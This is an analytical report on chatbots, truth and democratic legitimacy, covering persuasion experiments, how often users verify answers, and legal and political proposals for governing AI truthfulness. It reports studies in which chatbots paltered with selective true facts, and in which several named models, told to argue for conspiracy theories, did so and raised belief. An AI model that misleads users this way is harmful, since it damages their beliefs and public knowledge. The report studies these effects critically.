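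Accurate statements could still mislead. In the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate, belief in the theories rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. Costello and colleagues think the chatbot paltered, as the shop assistant trained with RLHF did, by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out context.

The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which the researchers explicitly allowed to invent evidence. When told to argue for the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14. All four write fluently, so whether they raised or lowered belief depended on how their developers had trained them to respond when asked to mislead.

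The truth had some advantage. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. In the fourth, arguing against a theory greatly changed what people said they would post on social media, while arguing for it changed little. Corrections also worked well, and left people in the first experiment about 6 points below where they had started. But the correction also came from a chatbot, straight after the first conversation, and people had already learned that the first conversation had misled them. They may have recognised the better argument, or believed the chatbot's latest message.

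Whether people like being misled is less clear. In Costello and colleagues' first two experiments, people rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory. But across all four experiments, counting only the conversations where the chatbot followed instructions, ratings were higher when it argued against the theory.

### How often people check

Confident wording does less harm if people check what they read. People surveyed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported double-checking chatbots' answers to a moderate degree (an average of 3.41), with wide variation. They neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise. Those who did check most often looked for more information online or reviewed the sources the chatbot provided.

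Self-reports can be unreliable, so Yazan and colleagues recorded which web pages their participants visited. Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one non-AI web page for every question, 54 did so for some questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it, which suggests that the wrong answers didn't look suspicious enough to prompt a search.

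Visiting ordinary websites to check the chatbot's answers did not predict more right answers, though consulting another AI system did. But the researchers had chosen questions on which web pages conflict, and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results. A search should be more useful for a question like the maximum dose of a common medicine, where a reliable leaflet exists.

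Cited sources also give readers a reason to believe an answer, but readers may respond to the presence of a link without opening it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of their answers. Even so, the students clicked on or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. They clicked on about 12 percent of the references from ChatGPT, which got the most attention. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to show how people generally behave, and satisfaction is not the same as belief. But if larger studies find the same pattern, links would often make an answer look verified to people who haven't checked it.

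Past experience also matters. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to accept a wrong answer, while those who thought a question too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept one. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have affected it. Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Perhaps frequent users have seen more mistakes, though the data can't show why. Both findings are hard to explain if people respond only to the text in front of them.

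None of these studies varied the chatbot's brand while keeping the text the same, or told people how often the chatbot had been right before. A researcher could test both by showing everyone the same paragraph and links, but attributing them to a well-known assistant, an unknown one or an anonymous forum post. The researcher could also tell some participants that the source had been right in 95 of its last 100 answers, and tell others 60. If form alone produced authority, people would believe the paragraph equally in every case.

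## Political legitimacy and who may set the standard of truth

More than a billion people use chatbots, and a handful of companies decide how the most popular ones answer. Readers of a newspaper that misreports a fact may find a correction in another paper. But when a company changes how its chatbot describes a tax, a war or a candidate, millions of people may get the new description on the same day, each in a private conversation. So even someone who finds a chatbot accurate can ask whether its owner has a right to so much influence over what the public believes.

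### The "truth oracle"

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, expects this influence to grow. In a talk at a journalism symposium, he predicted that within a decade chatbots could become the default source for factual answers, which people would treat as a "truth oracle". He thinks many common errors will become rarer as companies connect models to search and other tools (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’*). He compared chatbots to Wikipedia, which people once distrusted and many now consider authoritative.

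Narayanan meant this mainly as a forecast, though he added that the outcome is neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable. Current use is much lower. Abu-Fadel mentions a 2026 Pew survey in which 10 percent of Americans used chatbots as a truth oracle. CJR's *What the Future Looks Like* (2025) cites Reuters Institute figures showing that about 7 percent of adults and 15 percent of people under 25 used chatbots for news.

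The comparison with Wikipedia overlooks Wikipedia's public procedures. Anyone can read a page's history, see who disputed a sentence, and propose a change. A chatbot's user usually can't see why it gave one answer instead of another, or what its developers have changed. Even if chatbots became as accurate as Wikipedia, they could still lack the public procedures that give people a reason to accept Wikipedia's influence.

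Narayanan expects people to take "virtually all" straightforward factual questions, such as who is running for office, to chatbots. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) discusses a Washington Post report about an obscure website, run by one person, that had become a key source for chatbots' answers about the 2026 American midterm elections. Its owner meant no harm; the site just happened to suit language models. Some of its errors reached voters through chatbots. After the Post raised the matter, ChatGPT cited the site far less. Microsoft's Copilot did the same once the story ran, while Anthropic's citations of it increased.

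Voters hadn't chosen this website, and most had probably never heard of it. Chua quotes a misinformation researcher who thinks the "attack surface" has moved "upstream". A propagandist may no longer have to build an audience if he can get chatbots to cite him.

AI companies also have power over the people who find out the facts. Narayanan called the imbalance of power between these companies and publishers the "real crisis". A publisher needs chatbots to distribute its work more than an AI company needs any one publisher, so the company can pay less than the reporting is worth. If newsrooms shrink as a result, chatbots will have less reporting to draw on.

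### Three questions about power

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power over other people needs justification in three respects: what its holders use it for, how they exercise it, and who they are. A good purpose isn't enough. A man who breaks into his neighbours' houses to repair dangerous wiring has one, but he follows no proper procedure and has no authority to be there.

Suppose an AI company retrains its chatbot's answers about rent control, a policy that divides voters. Lazar's questions apply as follows:

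- *What for?* The company might want the answers to fit the research better, to avoid complaints, or to please a government that is thinking of regulating it. Users have good reason to accept the first purpose, but not the third.
- *How?* The company might announce the change, explain it, test the new answers for bias and consider objections. Or it might do none of these things.
- *By whom?* An engineer, a chief executive or an outside panel might make the decision. Whoever it is needs some claim to decide how millions of people first hear about rent control.

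Better accuracy helps mainly with the first question. Suppose every sentence in the new answer is true, but the answer covers the effects on new construction and leaves out those on existing tenants. The omission could still change how people vote, and the company would have decided for them which effects to consider.

Unelected newspaper editors also choose what to leave out. Readers tolerate this partly because newspapers compete, often have well-known political leanings, and print the same words for everyone, so critics can quote them. A chatbot's answers vary from user to user, which makes a slant harder to demonstrate, but users can ask it for the opposing case, which they can't do with a newspaper. It seems reasonable to demand more justification when more people rely on a system and when they would find it harder to notice a slant or switch to something else, so a small company's gardening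 chatbot needs very little.

### How much truth a democracy needs

Mark Coeckelbergh (2025), a philosopher of technology, argues that hallucination, misinformation, epistemic bubbles and relativism are political problems because they undermine democracy's "epistemic basis". He thinks this is especially clear on theories of democracy that go beyond minimalist ones, which require only that voters can replace their rulers in competitive elections. Deliberative theories, for example, also require citizens to give one another reasons, which is difficult if they disagree about basic facts.

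A town might have to decide whether to close its hospital when half the residents believe, based on one chatbot's answers, that the hospital loses money, and the other half believe, based on another's, that it makes a profit. They could still hold a vote and count it correctly, but they couldn't usefully debate costs. Minimalist theories of democracy also require some shared facts, since people can't replace their rulers without knowing who is on the ballot and when to vote. The one-person website was supplying this kind of information.

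Whether chatbots make public knowledge worse overall is an empirical question. They can correct false beliefs, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories, and a town that consulted an accurate chatbot might argue better than one that relied on rumour. Coeckelbergh points to education as one place to start. It could help people notice errors, but it wouldn't give them any say in how companies configure the systems.

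### Who writes the public's texts

In 2024 Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel were more hopeful about writing with machines. According to Becker (2026), in *Truth, text, and technology*, they welcome human-machine co-authorship as a way to move beyond "logocentrism", which is roughly the tradition that holds that words get their meaning and authority from the speaker behind them. If a text never needed such a speaker, a machine can help write it without taking anything away from it.

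Becker replies that democratic institutions can't work without authors, and she distinguishes two kinds. The *fictional author* is a symbolic figure, such as the People, God or the State, whose authority supports the institution. The *human author* is a person whose reading and writing keep the institution's texts open to change. German courts, for example, issue judgments "in the name of the people", but an accountable judge writes each one, and citizens can criticise it, appeal against it or campaign to change the law.

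She thinks generative AI threatens this arrangement because people may treat the results of data processing as indisputable truths. She would therefore limit language models to supporting tasks and let only people with democratic authority write and interpret institutional texts.

Officials already sign many texts they didn't write. Civil servants draft ministers' letters, and clerks draft judges' opinions. Legitimacy seems to require that an accountable person adopt the text, as a nurse does when she copies a dose into a patient's instructions. Dizikes (2026), in *Q&A*, reports a similar position from Deb Roy, who directs a centre for constructive communication at MIT. Roy calls for accountability and "answerability" in civic communication even when people use AI to write the words.

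Becker's concern is more persuasive when adopting a text becomes a formality. Suppose a model drafts 500 refusals a day for a benefits office, and one official signs them all. She is accountable for every letter but couldn't explain most of them to the people who received them. The office could assess how serious the problem is by asking her to defend a random sample of the decisions without the model's help.

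### The language in which people form their will

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, starts from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of conversation. Habermas holds that someone who speaks to reach an understanding makes three claims at once: that her statement is true, that it is appropriate under shared norms, and that she is sincere. Suppose a neighbour says, "You promised to turn the music down." The listener can reply that he never promised, that she has no right to tell him what to do, or that she doesn't really mind the noise. Habermas thinks a norm is valid only if everyone could approve it as a participant in this kind of discussion.

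Monti argues that a chatbot can produce sentences of the right form but can't back up any of the three claims, because it has no experience of the world, shares no social life with its users as an equal, and has no inner states to be sincere about. He calls such systems *linguistic machines*, which perform well in conversation without taking part in the search for mutual understanding. For example, he says that when developers ban certain words, the chatbot can't use them, contest the ban or revise it. This overstates the limits of current chatbots, which can produce good arguments against their own rules, although those arguments don't change the rules.

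Monti's political argument is about vocabulary. He borrows from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor the idea of *strong evaluation*, in which people judge their own desires as admirable or shameful, and they need words to do this. A woman who describes her long hours as "commitment" may want different things from one who describes them as "exploitation". If she often discusses her job with a chatbot that always says "commitment", her view of her own interests may change without anyone giving her an argument.

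Monti calls this risk *linguistic value capture*, adapting a concept from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Value capture occurs when someone has rich or unsettled values, enters a setting that offers an explicit and usually simpler version of them, and lets this version take over her reasoning. For example, a woman who takes up walking for health and pleasure may end up caring only about the step count on her watch. Chatbots could capture values more subtly because they can adapt their words to each user.

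He also thinks it could amount to *domination*, which the philosopher Philip Pettit defines as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices. Someone can dominate without ever interfering. A kind master still dominates his slave, because he could stop being kind whenever he liked. Similarly, a company that never slants its chatbot's vocabulary may still dominate users who have no way to stop it from doing so.

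Monti describes a danger but doesn't measure it. Schoolbooks and television have also shaped people's language without any input from them, and researchers would have to show that chatbots do this more strongly. Some of his evidence seems to count against value capture. He cites studies in which models' values varied so much with the language and the prompt that it was misleading to attribute stable values to them. A chatbot this inconsistent isn't a good way to spread one outlook. Monti answers that the same flexibility lets developers and expert users impose a perspective. This is plausible, since standard GPT-4o produced arguments for or against a conspiracy theory depending on its instructions.

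Monti also claims that a chatbot could respond to people's interests in the relevant sense only if it were a self-reflective agent. Pettit's theory doesn't seem to require this. A voting system isn't an agent, yet it helps protect people from arbitrary power because they can use it to remove officials. Users could likewise have some control over a chatbot through the people who configure it. So even if Monti is right that chatbots can't be partners in mutual understanding, ordinary politics could still remedy the domination he fears.

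### Where models may serve democracy

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reviewed attempts to use language models in democratic deliberation and decision-making. They found four roles:

- *Summarising:* a model condenses what thousands of people have submitted to a public consultation.
- *Aggregating:* a model turns many opinions into statements that more people can accept. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote new statements for this purpose, and 84 percent of participants said that the one assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".
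- *Representing:* a model predicts what a person would choose and stands in for her. One team tried this with survey data from Brazil's 2022 election.
- *Facilitating:* a model asks participants questions or keeps a discussion on topic.

Lazar and Manuali conclude that models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable apart from the results they produce. Suppose a model could predict a voter's choice perfectly, and the state counted the prediction instead of asking her. The election would have the same result, but she would have taken no part in it. People who disagree deeply also need a fair and transparent decision procedure. The losing side can demand a recount of paper ballots, but would find it much harder to check how a model had combined everyone's opinions.

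They are more optimistic about the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. For example, a tenants' association could use a chatbot to find out how each councillor voted on housing. But a truth oracle would also have most of its influence here, and Monti's worry about people's language concerns this sphere. Keeping models out of parliament therefore doesn't settle who should control them.

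Like language models, markets and bureaucracies process information for very large numbers of people and have to simplify it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed just enough good wheat into worse wheat to qualify for the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated, but they found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

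A model that summarises 10,000 comments about a planned road has to simplify, as a market does when it grades wheat. The model will probably report the common complaints accurately, but it may leave out the one letter pointing out that the route crosses an old mine. People can ask what the summaries leave out, who gains from that, and who can change them without first agreeing on whether the model understands anything, just as they can ask these questions about wheat grades without deciding whether a market understands wheat.

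### Careless speech

A legislature could respond by requiring companies to build truthful models. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, examined whether European law already does this. Their main concern isn't spectacular hallucinations but small errors, omissions and biases that only an expert would notice. They call text with these faults *careless speech*. A response counts as careless speech if it answers a factual prompt, if an average user would reasonably take it as true, and if it has at least one of these faults:

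- It contains a false or invented statement.
- It relies on one viewpoint where there is a well-established debate.
- It is true but lacks vital context.
- It gives no indication of uncertainty.
- It doesn't refer to any source.
- Its references have no real connection to the text they cite.
- It summarises a source inaccurately.

Wachter and colleagues distinguish careless speech from bullshit because developers do train current models partly to be truthful. They object that truth is only one of several aims and that companies don't take enough care over it.

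Careless speech can mislead individual readers and slowly damage public knowledge, as the Scots edition of Wikipedia illustrates. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by looking up words one by one in a dictionary and keeping English sentence structure. Few people read the pages closely enough to object. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote as though Scots were English with an accent. They suspect the errors spread from Wikipedia into the model. One answer can't establish the cause, but errors could plausibly circulate this way, especially if people use models to write more pages.

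The definition is very broad. If a user asks for the capital of France and the chatbot answers "Paris" without a source, that seems to count as careless speech. A duty to minimise all seven faults would need an order of priority, because a chatbot that attached references and qualifications to everything would be tiresome to use.

### Gaps in European law

Wachter and colleagues found no general legal duty to tell the truth in the European Union. The table summarises the main laws and proposals they considered in mid-2024:

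| Law or proposal | What it does | Why it misses most careless speech |
|---|---|---|
| Charter of Fundamental Rights | Protects free expression, among other rights | Binds mainly public bodies, and protects many false statements |
| AI Act | Requires companies to disclose that users are dealing with a chatbot, and to document general-purpose models | Doesn't require true output |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data | Being misinformed isn't one of these harms |
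| AI Liability Directive (proposed) | Would help people claim for harm that AI systems cause | Claimants would have to prove a specific harm and trace it to the system |
| Digital Services Act | Regulates platforms and search engines | Covers mainly services that host other people's content, while a chatbot generates its own |

The AI Act also requires providers of the largest models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, to test their models and reduce "systemic risks". Regulators could count disinformation among those risks, but Wachter and colleagues doubted that they would count careless speech.

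The EU has since adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, and the European Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive. The case for applying the Digital Services Act to chatbots is also stronger now that many of them search the web for users, much as a search engine does.

Some professions already have duties of this kind. Advertisers, for example, must describe products accurately even when a model writes the advertisement. Such duties are easiest to extend to developers of specialised systems. A chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care does much the same job as a nurse, so a court or legislature could hold its provider to similar standards. A general chatbot doesn't match any single profession. Wachter and colleagues suggest archives and libraries as a model, since these must keep accurate records and often preserve a range of sources.

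In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Google's autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed the name of a food-supplement company's chairman. Neither suggestion had any basis in fact. The court knew that Google's software had drawn them from other users' searches, but it reasoned that users expect suggestions to have some real connection with the name they typed, and that Google was responsible because its own program had produced them. By the same reasoning, an AI company couldn't excuse a harmful falsehood by pointing out that its model only predicts likely words.

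The ruling has two limits. Google had to act only after someone reported a violation, and didn't have to check every suggestion in advance. The chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation, whereas no single speaker of Scots has a comparable claim if a chatbot misrepresents the language.

### A duty with no sole arbiter

To fill these gaps, Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty on providers to minimise careless speech. Companies would have to bring their models closer to established fact and use a representative range of sources. They would report to public institutions and civil society on how they did this, and consult local people on especially contentious subjects. The public would also help decide how models are trained further and what they refuse to discuss, and no single body, public or private, would be the "sole arbiter of truth".

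When Wachter and colleagues discuss governing truth democratically, they are concerned with how people investigate, debate and justify claims, and they avoid committing themselves to one theory of truth. A vote can't determine whether a medicine works, but the public could reasonably help decide which languages a company must test its chatbot in, how it should handle complaints, or which moral positions an answer about abortion should mention.

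Someone still has to decide which subjects are open to debate. If an oil company got the causes of climate change classified as an open question, the requirement for varied sources would give its view more space than the evidence supports. An official who classified a real scientific dispute as settled could shut out critics who later proved right. Public participation makes either abuse easier to notice, but well-funded groups are good at taking part in consultations.

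### Truth-seeking as a condition of government contracts

The United States has tried a narrower approach. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

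In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

The truth-seeking principle resembles parts of the duty that Wachter and colleagues propose, particularly on uncertainty. But their duty would apply to every provider, whereas the order applies only to what the government buys. The order is less intrusive because any customer may specify what it wants, and companies can still sell a different model to everyone else. If companies prefer not to maintain separate versions, however, the order could also affect what other customers get.

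The neutrality principle is harder to defend as neutral, because the government chose the bias it most objects to as the order's example. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma that models must not favour. A later president could keep the phrase "truth-seeking" and choose the opposite example.

The order does better on two of Lazar's three questions than on the third. Truthful software is a good purpose, and an elected president has authority over federal purchasing. The procedure is weaker because the executive branch both writes the standard and judges whether a company has met it. Companies that depend on government contracts may also try to guess what officials want and change their models more than the order requires.

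### Whether anyone may define truth

One objection to both approaches is that a government with the power to define truth will use it to protect itself. Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, for example. A rule against "false" political answers would help any government that wanted to hide its mistakes.

Yet democratic states already make official decisions about truth. A judge may decide whether a damaging statement about someone was true, and a regulator may decide whether a medicine's label is accurate. People mostly accept these decisions because officials consider a narrow question, hear evidence and give reasons, and because a higher court can overturn their decisions. The objection is therefore strongest against a general power to decide which answers are true, especially if nobody can appeal.

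The objection also can't justify leaving everything to the companies. A chatbot has to respond somehow to a question about rent control, even if only by declining to answer, and its developers influence the response. If the state stays out, a private company sets the standard, and its users can't vote out its managers. The alternatives therefore have to be compared with what companies do now.

One alternative is to regulate how companies behave without specifying what their chatbots should output. A law could require companies to publish the standing instructions they give their models, announce major changes to answers on political subjects, let independent researchers test those answers, and respond to reported errors within a set time. A regulator could enforce most of this without taking a position on political questions such as rent control. Somebody would still have to decide what counts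 as an error, but disagreements would be about particular answers and would take place in public.

Narayanan proposes giving journalists a "seat at the table" when AI companies shape their algorithms, and compares the idea to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. Journalists know a lot about judging sources, but their employers sell articles to AI companies, so journalists would have a financial interest in which sources chatbots use. A board would need members without that interest, and it would have little effect if the company were free to ignore its decisions.

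Competition also limits each company's power, because a user who suspects a slant can compare several chatbots. But Monti notes that major political actors increasingly compete to develop models that reflect their own worldviews. If each party's supporters relied on their own chatbot, no single company would control what everyone believed, but the town would be no closer to agreeing on the hospital's finances. If residents all trusted one chatbot, they might get the same figures, but its owner would have far more power over them.

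The trade-off is less severe for facts that some office has the authority to settle. Election officials decide who is on the ballot, so every chatbot, whatever its owner's politics, could take the list from them instead of from a one-person website. No office can settle what effects rent control has. On questions like that, a chatbot can set out the evidence and the main arguments and cite its sources, so that people who distrust its owner can check them.
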